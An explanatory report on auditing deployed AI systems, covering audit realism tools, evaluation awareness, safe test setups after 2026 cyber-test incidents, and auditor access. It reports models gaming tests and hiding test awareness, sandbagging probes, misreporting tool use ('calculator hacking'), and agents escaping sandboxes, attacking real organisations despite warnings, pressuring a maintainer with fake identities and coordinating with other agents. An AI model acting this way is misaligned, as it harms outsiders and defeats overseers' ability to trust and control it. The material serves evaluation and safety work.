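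Real prompts and tools can make an audit's environment more realistic, but not its scenario. Souly and colleagues inspected the requests that Claude Code sends and built a close copy of its tools and context management. On ordinary coding tasks, the models they tested could barely distinguish the copy's transcripts from real Claude Code sessions. The best of them, a preview of Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models still recognised the sabotage scenarios as tests.

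### Putting the target inside its real scaffold

Dish, an add-on for Petri that Meridian Labs developed with AISI, runs the target inside a real scaffold (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI or Google's Gemini CLI) instead of a copy. The scaffold runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment on the auditor's machine. It supplies the system prompt and tools, so the auditor model can no longer make them up. The auditor model still writes the user's messages and most of the tool results.

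Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* describes the mechanism. With invented details for a billing program, one tool call goes as follows:

1. The auditor model writes the user's message, "The invoice test is failing, please fix the code but leave the tests alone", and tells the scaffold to continue.
2. Claude Code adds its system prompt, its tool definitions and a block of facts about the computer, such as the working directory and the date.
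3. Those facts describe the sandbox and would contradict the story. Dish finds the block by its format and shows it to the auditor model, which changes the directory from `/root` to `/home/dana/billing`.
4. The target receives the assembled text and calls the file-reading tool on `test_invoice.py`.
5. Dish intercepts the call and passes it to the auditor model, which writes a plausible test file.
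6. Dish returns this text to the target as the tool's result, and the target decides what to do next.

A few planning tools, such as Claude Code's to-do list, run normally without the auditor model. The auditor model simulates in text everything else the target tries to do to files or networks, so the target can't cause the damage it could with working tools, but the auditor model has to keep an imaginary computer consistent for the whole session. To reduce how much the auditor model has to invent, Meridian Labs' *Dish* lets a scenario specify a sandbox containing a real code repository, so that the target's file reads can return real content.

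According to the same page, the target receives exactly the prompt, tool definitions and context format it would receive in production. That is a fair description of what the client program sends, apart from the rewritten details. But Dish reproduces only the client side of a deployment. The provider's router, filters and numerical precision are those the auditor's API account gets, which may differ from what a subscriber gets. The client side also matches only if the auditor installs the version that customers have and keeps its default settings.

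Dish has built-in support for only three coding agents. To audit the pharmacy's assistant, an auditor could write a Dish adapter for the assistant's scaffold, or give ordinary Petri the pharmacy's real system prompt and tool definitions. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* recommends Dish for measuring how a deployed coding agent behaves, and ordinary Petri for testing a specific hypothesis, because the auditor can then freely vary the prompt and tools.

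### The realism win rate

Counting how often a target mentions a test gives only a lower limit on evaluation awareness, because a model can recognise a test and not mention it. Asking a model whether a transcript comes from a test can produce false positives. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) tried this with Sonnet 4.5 in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, and the model sometimes confidently labelled real Claude Code sessions as tests.

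They preferred a comparison. A judge model sees two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and has to rank them by realism. The realism win rate is the share of comparisons in which it picks the audit as the real one:

$$\text{realism win rate} = \frac{\text{comparisons in which the audit passes as real}}{\text{all comparisons}}$$

If a judge compares an audit with 25 real transcripts and picks the audit twice, the rate is 8%. A rate of 50% means the judge can't tell the audit from real use, since guessing would give the same rate.

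How often a judge picks the audit as real depends on the judge and on the real transcripts. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, picked ordinary Petri audits as real in 66% of comparisons in one experiment, but it may have misjudged what real conversations look like. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare real transcripts with each other, it tended to rank conversations with harmful requests as less realistic than ordinary coding sessions. An audit about something harmful is therefore less likely to be picked as real, however good its prompt and tools are.

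### Giving the auditor model real material

Kissane and colleagues used standard Petri but gave the auditor model a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and code to copy or adapt. They ran ten audits of each of five reward-hacking scenarios, all of which included an impossible test and an instruction not to modify the tests. Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor, target and judge. The judge compared the audits with sessions from the first author's use of Claude Code.

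With the real system prompt and tool definitions, the average realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The judge much less often cited a "too clean" environment as its reason for spotting an audit, which may partly explain the rise. It cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor model has more trouble keeping track of a more complicated environment.

The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. In a repeat with Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for reward hacking, the rate rose slightly, but the error bars were large.

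Real system prompts and tools helped much less in a scenario about shutdown, because the task itself made it recognizable as a test. The target, this time Sonnet 4, learned that a new version would replace it and had the chance to block its own shutdown. With real prompts and tools alone, the win rate against a mixture of coding sessions and unusual or harmful chats stayed near 0%. Rewriting the scenario to be more detailed and plausible raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real prompts and tools to the rewritten scenario raised it only to 19.3%.

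Chat audits have a similar problem. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes an attempt to improve the user's messages with a model that imitates real ones, in audits for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The win rate of the opening message, judged alone, rose from 23% to 47%, close to the 50% mark, but whole conversations became no more realistic. The judge kept noticing that the subject was harmful and that the story developed more neatly than real crises usually do. An auditor of the pharmacy's assistant would face this problem even with the pharmacy's exact prompt, because the auditor model still decides how the customer's story unfolds.

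### Results with Dish

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested Dish on 24 coding scenarios: 12 originals and a reworded version of each. Most were high-stakes, such as those that gave the model a chance to copy itself elsewhere or sabotage a competitor. Each target ran in its own developer's scaffold, and another instance of the same model judged the transcripts.

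| Target | Ordinary Petri | Dish |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1% | 3% |

The realism win rate rose for all five targets but stayed far below 50%, and only the gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. The targets mentioned tests about as often as before. Scores for concerning behaviour, Petri's overall measure of misalignment, also changed little for most targets, rising slightly for some and falling slightly for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The largest change was for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 0.31 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1.

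High-stakes tasks explain only part of the low win rates. In a separate experiment, the researchers took the opening messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions and had the audit recreate the rest of each session. The judge then compared each recreation with the original, so the task was the same in both. Used alone, neither Dish nor the paper's other technique raised the win rate to 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. AISI got much better results on ordinary tasks with its copy of Claude Code. It tested older models, which may have been worse at spotting simulations, but the two studies also used different transcripts and questions.

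The other technique, critique refinement, revises what the auditor model writes. Before each message or tool result goes to the target, a separate instance of the target model identifies what makes the draft look like a test. The auditor model revises the draft, and the critic's model picks the more realistic version. In the fullest version used in the main experiments, four drafts each go through two rounds of revision and are then compared in a knockout. On 149 general Petri scenarios, this raised the win rate from 10% to 26% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5.

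Combining Dish with four rounds of critique refinement gave the highest win rate for every target in the coding scenarios, including 9% for GPT-5.5. The combination also made targets talk less about being tested. For Opus 4.7, the average awareness score fell from 0.31 with Dish alone to 0.01 with the combination.

However, more realistic audits can drift from their purpose. Under critique refinement, the score for how well the GPT-5.5 audits followed their seed instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73, because GPT-5.5's criticisms often strayed from that purpose. The method also lets the model under test influence its own test. A model could sabotage the audit by giving bad advice. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this but did not investigate it.

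### Replaying recorded conversations

An auditor can avoid inventing a user by starting from a real conversation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI does this. Software takes a recorded ChatGPT conversation, cuts it off after one of the user's messages, and has a new model write the next reply. Graders then count how often the new replies contain any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour to forecast the rates after release.

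The study used about 1.3 million conversations. To measure how recognisable the replays were, OpenAI had separate calls to GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real traffic. GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of the conversations from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real traffic. The rates for replays were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real traffic on this and two other measures of awareness.

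Among kinds of disallowed content whose frequency changed by at least half after a release, the replays predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual sets of difficult prompts.

Tools make replay harder because a new model may call a tool that the old one never used, and the files and websites involved may have changed since. To address this, OpenAI took about 120,000 Codex sessions by its own employees and had a model simulate the tool results. When the simulator had no additional resources, a judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one in 11.6% of comparisons. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only access to network services.

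This figure is not directly comparable with the results for Dish, because OpenAI's judge compared two continuations of the same real conversation, while most of the Dish comparisons compared a wholly invented high-stakes scenario with an unrelated real session. But it suggests how much a simulator gains from records of the actual environment.

Ahlqvist and colleagues describe a related method, LURE (Ivanov and Africa, 2026). It replays a real agent session and adds a test request at the end, so the auditor can still choose what to test. They report that its realism approaches that of genuine conversations.

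All of these methods need records of real people's conversations, which may mention their health or their employer. OpenAI limited its ChatGPT study to users who allow it to use their data for improving models, removed identifying information automatically, and published only aggregate figures. It also left out temporary chats and business and API traffic. These exclusions protect privacy but make the sample less representative. For instance, the pharmacy's customers reach the model through the API, so the sample would include none of their conversations.

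An outside auditor usually can't get such recordings, so OpenAI also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting their conversations be published. Forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations per model were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but WildChat contains ordinary chats and provides little evidence about agents.

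Old recordings can also carry traces of the model that wrote them. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) had models replace up to nine messages at the end of recorded conversations and then judge whether the resulting conversations came from tests. Conversations that Claude originally wrote still scored differently from those by GPT or Gemini models. The paper recommends using recordings from the judge's own model family. This is a problem for anyone who tests Claude with WildChat, and it may have affected the absolute win rates of Claude models in the audits above, since both research teams used WildChat for some comparisons.

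### Why behaviour barely moved

Real prompts and tools made audits more realistic but changed the targets' behaviour little. Similarly, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that better seeds and a filter for implausible messages reduced Claude models' mentions of being tested by a median of 47.3%, while rates of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar for most targets.

Perhaps realism matters little for these models because they act much the same whether or not they suspect a test. Ahlqvist and colleagues think current models rarely game evaluations. If so, older and cruder audits are more trustworthy than the low win rates suggest.

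But the gains in realism may also have been too small to matter. A win rate of 21% means that Sonnet 4.6 still identified the audit in 79% of comparisons. A model that behaves well whenever a test seems likely would have had good reason to behave well both before and after the improvement. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is at least 99% sure whether it is being tested or deployed, and no audit here came close to making a model that sure it was deployed.

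The samples were also small. With 50 audits in each condition, as in the experiment by Kissane and colleagues, a true rise in reward hacking from 20% to 30% would be statistically significant only about one time in five, so finding no significant change is weak evidence that nothing changed.

Unspoken awareness of being tested is harder to rule out. OpenAI's detector recognised nearly every conventional test, but in the alignment tests GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being tested in only 1.2% to 26.8% of samples. The detector was answering a direct question, so the gap doesn't prove that GPT-5.2 noticed the tests without saying so, but it does show that a model's silence is poor evidence that it hasn't noticed. Judges also miss any awareness that appears only in reasoning they can't read. Ahlqvist and colleagues had full reasoning for Sonnet 4.6, summaries for Opus 4.8, and sometimes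 neither for GPT-5.5, which may partly explain GPT-5.5's low awareness scores.

Researchers can even train a model not to mention that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes training data in which the model's replies contain a marker during tests but not in ordinary chats, and an editing step removes any mention of testing from the text. A model that fully learned this would treat tests differently without saying so.

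Behaviour changed more under critique refinement. Scores for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and fell for GPT-5.5. In one scenario, the target was a shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. When the system prompt stated this openly and the user bluntly asked for MDMA, Sonnet 4.6 refused nine times. In the refined version, the prompt read like ordinary shop software and the user like an ordinary customer. Sonnet 4.6 searched the listings, returned a ranked table of sellers, and did not refuse until the next turn. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 refused both versions.

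Sonnet 4.6 may have done worse on the refined request because the harm was less obvious, so the result doesn't show that it had behaved well earlier only because it recognised the blunt version as a test. The drop for GPT-5.5 has a similar explanation. In a scenario at a power station, it had alerted the regulator against orders when faced with falsified emissions data. The refined audit never reached such an emergency, so nothing prompted the same response. Anthropic saw a related effect with Petri 2.0, where some targets missed temptations that the more realistic scenarios had made less obvious.

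Realism can also make a model look better, so an artificial audit can overstate misbehavior as well as understate it. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite Gram, a study of Gemini agents by Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026), in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave cut measured sabotage to nearly zero.

The real prompt and tools affect what the model does, even if it never suspects it is being tested. The largest error in OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. OpenAI attributes the error mainly to differences between the replay environment and the production service. It estimates that if the two had matched perfectly, its largest error for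 any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

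## Auditing a system whose tools act on real accounts and networks

Letting the agent use working tools makes a test more like the production service, but the agent's mistakes then have real effects. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant can reorder a prescription, charge the customer's card and message her doctor. An auditor testing whether a misleading message can make it order twice has to decide in advance whether the second order should reach the warehouse, who pays for it, and whether a real doctor should get a message about it.

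### Four ways to set up the tools

The safest option is to simulate the tools, as Dish mostly does. The assistant asks for a reorder, another model replies "order confirmed", and no order is placed. The auditor can also use a sealed copy of the product, where the tools work on a replica of the pharmacy's systems with invented customers and no outside connection. A third option is to use the real product with test accounts. The auditor logs in as a customer the pharmacy created for the audit, with a card and phone number the auditor controls. Finally, the auditor can give the real product open internet access, letting it reach any website and write to anyone.

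| Set-up | Realism | Risk to outsiders | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tool results | Lowest, since a model invents the results | Almost none | Fair: the scenario stays the same, but the invented results vary |
| Sealed copy | Working software, but smaller and tidier than the original | Low while the seal holds | Best: every run can start from the same state |
| Real product, test accounts | High: real prompt, tools and filters, but accounts with little history | Limited by what the accounts can do | Uncertain: the company can change the product between runs |
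| Real product, open internet | Highest | Highest, since the agent can reach strangers | Worst: websites change, and one run can affect the next |

A good sealed copy takes a lot of work to build. AISI's Zero Energy network took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Running it is much cheaper, with a median cost of $168 for a run with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security. The copy lacks the cloud login services, real users and leftover old systems found in most company networks, and AISI had to turn off a Windows security feature that worked badly inside the simulation.

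An isolated test environment can also fail to contain a model. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of one through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

An AISI protocol classifies isolation by which tools the model can use, whether it can break out into its host machine, and what it can reach over the network. A test account also needs a limit on what its login permits, because the agent uses the product's real connections.

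### What the whole product revealed in ChatGPT Agent

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 shows what testing the real product adds. OpenAI gave CAISI early access, which helped the team understand how the system was built, and the team later attacked the released version. According to OpenAI, CAISI found two new vulnerabilities that could, under certain circumstances, have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. CAISI reported the problems immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

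The full attack, which also hijacked the agent, worked about half the time, but OpenAI does not say how many attempts it made. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), a notice from CAISI's parent agency, confirms the collaboration but refers readers to the companies' posts for details. An attacker who fails with one user can try another, so the exact rate matters little here.

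The attack depended on the whole product. An auditor with only the weights could have measured how easily outside text hijacks the model, but not what a hijacker could then do with the user's logged-in accounts. An ordinary security review might have found the two software flaws and dismissed them as harmless, as CAISI did at first. Testers can study this kind of attack without a real victim by playing both attacker and user on accounts they own.

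Starting in May 2025, AISI tested the protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Tests of the complete product revealed configuration faults that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. These faults were in the connections between parts, so testing each part alone could have missed them. OpenAI also let AISI read the monitoring models' reasoning and switch off some of the other protections, so AISI could look for weaknesses in those models more directly.

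OpenAI had also turned off account bans for AISI. By the end, developing an attack that worked across many harmful requests triggered so many warnings that an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finishing. The attacks therefore show weaknesses in the filters, but a member of the public would have had more difficulty exploiting them than AISI did.

### What went wrong in 2026

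In 2026, several tests of AI models' hacking ability affected people outside the tests. The models had access to an open network, by design or by mistake, and lacked some of their usual safeguards, so none of the tests involved a public product.

AISI's incident happened on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of data. In July, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two ranges. It left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations across 10 of the runs.

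Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only to selected organisations, took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but in several cases only people's vigilance prevented it.

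The ten runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login token that another company's agent had left exposed. When agents have open network access, resetting the test machines between runs may not remove what earlier agents left online.

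AISI had left its sandbox's network open on purpose, and none of the agents broke out of the sandbox. But AISI had not reconsidered the open network quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. The unsanctioned actions began on July 25, but AISI noticed them only on July 28, when its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. It then stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. Monitoring designed for the evaluation could have detected the actions days earlier.

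Anthropic's incidents began with a misunderstanding about internet access in test environments built by Irregular, a security company. Claude had to break into a fictional company's systems. According to the prompt, it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was live. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which its models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. One organisation's web domain matched the name of a fictional target. The two organisations Anthropic initially reached had not noticed the intrusion.

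Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later added a fourth incident, which occurred in January 2026 and appeared in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

On August 4, OpenAI published a statement on third-party cyber tests of its models. It covered AISI's incident and one at Irregular, where a model told it was offline attacked a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces its customers' disclosures to the same underlying problem, so they should not count as separate failures of different test environments. Irregular had checked the fictional company's name when it built the test but missed the little-known real domain.

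Such incidents are hard to find in trial runs. Irregular says they occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 runs would have less than a 10% chance of producing one. Not every evaluator has found them. In an initial scan of its own tests, METR (2026), an independent evaluation organisation, found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties.

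None of these rates measures how often a public product attacks outsiders. AISI had disabled the cyber classifiers. Anthropic's models had their safety training but lacked the classifiers and monitoring that accompany its general releases, and Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the attacks. The tasks also told the models to break into something. An auditor who switches off a filter to measure capability also removes a protection for outsiders, so the test environment has to provide that protection instead.

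### Why written limits are not enough

The easiest precaution is to tell the agent what it may not touch. In July, Anthropic thought a prompt that clearly stated the scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet in its incidents. That is plausible for incidents where the model wrongly believed everything it could reach was part of the exercise.

AISI's later investigation gives reason to doubt that instructions would always work. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 continued its attack even when told repeatedly that its targets were real people unrelated to the test. When Anthropic replayed the run from a chosen point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. The 83% applies only to a run that had already reached that point. Among complete runs,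 9 of 43 (21%) included any unsanctioned action. Still, the replays show that the same situation can be far riskier with one model than with another, so an auditor can't assume that a test that was safe with last year's model is safe with a new one.

AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. A written scope is still useful because without one the auditor can't say which actions broke the rules.

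### Precautions and what they cost

The pharmacy and the auditor should agree on a written list of every system and person the assistant may contact, and the network should block everything else. For the reorder test, the list might include the live assistant, one customer account and two phone numbers, one standing in for the doctor's. Irregular recommends rechecking invented names before each run, because someone may have since registered a matching domain.

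Blocking the network makes a test much less realistic when the agent normally searches the web. The agent may fail at something it could otherwise do, or infer from the blocked connection that it is being tested. Saved web pages and a local store of common tools would restore some of the realism. Internet access was previously standard in AISI's cyber tests, but AISI now requires a specific justification for it.

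Each login should exist only for the audit, give access only to test data, and stop working when the auditor cancels it. The token that GPT-5.6 Sol picked up shows how a credential can remain usable by agents in other runs. Outsiders can also misuse credentials. In March 2026, attackers stole one of METR's keys for public models and used a substantial amount of credit. However, a new account has no history, so fraud checks may flag it, and an assistant with memory has no past interactions to draw on. The pharmacy can add several years of invented orders, but these will probably be neater than a real customer's.

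A prepaid card with $50 on it limits the damage from repeated orders, and a cap on messages limits how many reach the doctor's inbox. If the system logs each blocked payment, the auditor still learns that the assistant tried to spend $500. But the auditor can't see what would have happened after a successful payment, such as whether the assistant would have noticed the mistake and asked for a refund.

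**The audit needs a person who can stop the run.** This person needs the authority to act alone and a switch that cuts off the network as well as the model. Nobody can watch continuously for the 42.6 hours that GPT-6 Astra typically needed to solve Zero Energy, so most of the monitoring has to rely on automatic alerts. Alerts are difficult to design for a hacking test because, as Irregular points out, existing tools flag most of the attacks that the test is supposed to contain. They are easier to design for the pharmacy audit, where any message to a number that isn't on the list is a reason to stop. Monitoring doesn't make the test less realistic if the agent can't detect it, but requiring a person to approve every payment does, unless customers have to approve payments too.

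**Clean-up.** AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there. After each pharmacy run, the auditor should cancel the orders, clear the assistant's memory and check the tool log for anything still active. This also keeps one run from influencing the next. A test of how the assistant changes over weeks of use depends on that influence, so the auditor should clean up only at the end.

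**Notice to people affected.** The pharmacy has to agree to the test, but pharmacists who know which orders are fake may handle them differently. Telling only the manager and someone who can stop a shipment keeps the test more realistic, but an employee may waste time on a false order. If the agent reaches an outsider, the auditor has to tell them, because they may not find out on their own. Telling them after the run doesn't make the test less realistic, but it can be slow without preparation. OpenAI learned of AISI's incident on August 3, six days after AISI had detected it. The auditor should therefore agree on emergency contacts at the provider, the host and the pharmacy before the first run.

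AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the July incident, tightened internet controls, added real-time monitoring and redesigned its tests. AISI resumed most of its evaluations about two months later.

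## What access an external auditor needs

An auditor can open an ordinary account and start sending requests, but only the companies that run the system can provide test accounts, emergency contacts and server logs. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that requests and replies alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. A model accepts so many inputs that the auditor has to guess which ones matter, and typical test sets miss failures such as backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour. From requests and replies alone, the auditor also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers without fixing the underlying fault.

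With access to the model's weights, an auditor can run stronger attacks, examine the model's internal workings and train it further to bring out dormant abilities. The auditor can use documents such as source code and internal test results to decide where to look. Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors need deeper access to scrutinize a system more closely, and that people need to know what access an auditor had to interpret the audit properly.

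Cen and Alur value black-box access because it gives evidence about the specific system under audit. They say the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how that system would behave in practice. This is a strong argument for black-box access to a live service, but the guarantee fails if the provider treats the auditor's account differently from a customer's. An auditor of a live endpoint therefore needs the same replies customers get and enough internal information to interpret them.

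### A fixed system and a known configuration

The auditor needs the provider either to keep the system fixed or to give notice of changes. Otherwise, the auditor can't tell whether a week of results describes one system. A fixed snapshot covers only the weights, so the notice must also cover changes to prompts, filters, tools and routing. It doesn't have to reveal much. "Biology classifier replaced, November 4, 14:00 UTC" would be enough for the auditor to split the results at that point.

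*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) recommends continued access to a model after a newer one replaces it. Other evaluators can then repeat the test, and the developer can't publish only its best runs without being found out.

A fixed snapshot is less useful for finding out what customers get. If the pharmacy's assistant moved to a new snapshot on Tuesday, an auditor who stays on the old one is testing something no customer uses. Notice of changes is better for this purpose, and it also lets the auditor know when to test again. AISI's examples of changes to a deployed system that could justify new tests include a new tool such as web search, a longer context window, and a service that lets customers train the model further.

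The auditor needs the served configuration to work out what caused a result, and has to get it from both the pharmacy and the provider. The configuration can also help the auditor choose better tests. For example, if the auditor learns that the router sends long conversations to a smaller model, they can make half of the test conversations long, because a set of short questions might never reach that model.

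### Reasoning text, filter decisions and tool logs

Services often show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning. The raw reasoning helps an auditor judge whether good behaviour in a test is likely to continue in real use.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might cause its developer to remove the ability being tested or block the model's release. A model might sandbag, or deliberately perform badly, to avoid this. GPT-5.5 did not, scoring 99.6% on one task and 100% on two others. But its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of samples, compared with none in a control condition. An auditor who saw only the answers would have concluded that GPT-5.5 doesn't sandbag,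 whereas the reasoning supports the narrower conclusion that it didn't sandbag in a test it often seemed to recognise.

Reasoning text can also help an auditor tell a refusal from a real lack of ability, as Charnock and colleagues point out, though it is not a complete record.

Filter decisions show which part of the system stopped a request. For each request, the provider could record which filters ran, what they decided and which model wrote the reply. With this record, the auditor would know whether a filter or the model refused to discuss ibuprofen. But an attacker could use a log of filter scores to see how close each attempt came to succeeding. The provider can reduce this risk by giving the auditor decisions without scores, or by holding back the scores until the tests are over.

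Tool logs record what the system did, which may differ from what it told the user. The pharmacy's assistant might tell a customer that it has cancelled her order when the cancellation failed, or place an order twice but report only one. The pharmacy has the logs for its own tools, and the provider has those for any tools it runs on its servers. The auditor needs both sets, with a shared identifier for each request to match the entries.

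### Versions with and without safeguards

An auditor who has a version with the safeguards off as well as the public one can see how much each layer of protection contributes. Suppose an auditor sends the same 200 harmful requests to three versions of a system, with these invented results:

| Version | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Public system | 4 |
| Filters off | 36 |
| Filters off and trained refusals removed | 170 |

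From the first row alone, the auditor couldn't tell whether the model lacked the knowledge to help or had good protection. The other rows show that it usually has the knowledge, that most of the protection comes from the trained refusals, and that harmful answers would rise from 4 to 36 if the filters failed.

Sharing a version of the model without safeguards is dangerous. Charnock and colleagues consider a malicious evaluator who uses one to help with a cyberattack. They suggest security measures from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically and logs of everything the evaluator does.

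### Enough requests

A rare fault in a small part of the traffic takes a surprisingly large number of requests to find. Suppose a provider sends 5% of requests to a variant of the system, and the variant fails on 2% of them. If the rest of the system never fails, the chance that any one request fails is $0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.001$. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the number of requests $n$ must satisfy

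$$1 - 0.999^n \geq 0.95, \quad\text{so}\quad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994.$$

The auditor therefore needs about 3,000 requests. With 300, the chance would be only about 26%.

Better access can replace most of these requests. If the provider let the auditor send requests directly to the variant, about 150 would give the same 95% chance. A routing label on each reply would also show that a variant exists, which a single failure among 3,000 unlabelled replies would not.

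The calculation assumes that each request has an independent chance of reaching the variant. If the provider instead assigns 5% of accounts to it, an auditor with one account has a 95% chance of never reaching it, however many requests they send. The auditor would need 59 accounts for a 95% chance that at least one was assigned to the variant.

Detecting a change in the failure rate takes far more requests than seeing one failure. An auditor needs about 23,500 requests before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% at the usual 5% significance level. Ordinary rate limits can make such a test impossible.

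In tests of agents, the length of each attempt matters as well as the number of attempts. According to OpenAI, raising the token budget in AISI's simulated networks from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. Evaluators also need time to design tests and fix mistakes. Apollo and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

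The auditor needs an agreement that protects its accounts from bans, or the provider's defences may end the test before it has produced enough data. The agreement should also cover slower responses and silent changes of model. If another company hosts the endpoint, it should be part of the agreement too. The auditor also needs some accounts without this protection, to test how well the bans work.

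### Declared and anonymous accounts

A declared account is one that the provider knows belongs to an auditor. The provider can give it logs, raw reasoning and exemptions, but can also handle its requests differently from customers' requests. This could be deliberate, as when a dishonest relay recognises an auditor and sends every request to the genuine model. It could also be accidental, as an engineer might put auditors on a separate group of servers for convenience, where the auditors would miss a routing fault that affects customers.

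An auditor with an anonymous account gets the same service as a customer, including any limits, bans and faults. But the auditor gets no internal records, may lose access halfway through the test, and can still stand out by asking too many alarming questions.

An auditor can test the pharmacy's assistant with the pharmacy's knowledge but without telling the provider. Requests sent through the pharmacy's website reach the provider through the pharmacy's account, mixed with real customers' messages, and the pharmacy can still supply its logs to the auditor. This works best for ordinary requests, because too many alarming questions could lead the provider to restrict the pharmacy's account.

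Using both kinds of account can reveal special treatment:

1. The auditor writes 1,000 requests of the same general kind.
2. A random draw assigns 500 to the declared account and 500 to a group of anonymous accounts.
3. Both sets go out over the same hours, with the same settings.
4. The auditor compares the results.

Each request goes out only once, because a provider that saw the same unusual wording twice could link the accounts.

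Suppose the declared account gets 40 refusals (8%) and the anonymous accounts get 70 (14%). If the provider treated all the accounts alike, a gap this large in either direction would occur by chance about once in 400 such comparisons. The auditor should then check whether an agreed exemption explains the gap. A promise only to suspend bans would not explain the declared account's lower refusal rate, which might instead come from a weaker filter for evaluators. The auditor should also compare the anonymous accounts with one another, since the provider may be trying out different settings on different customers.

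Similar results are weaker evidence. If the true refusal rates were 8% and 10%, a test of this size would detect the difference only about one time in five. The comparison also covers only what is visible from both accounts, so it can't show whether the provider reads the declared account's requests more closely.

### A real access package

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and listed what OpenAI had provided. The table compares that list with the needs described above.

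| Need | What METR lists |
|---|---|
| Fixed snapshot | The final checkpoint, through an API |
| Served configuration | A guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for outside assessors |
| Raw reasoning | Yes, through an API |
| Filter decisions | Not listed |
| Version without safeguards | A "railfree" version |
| Number of requests | Not listed |
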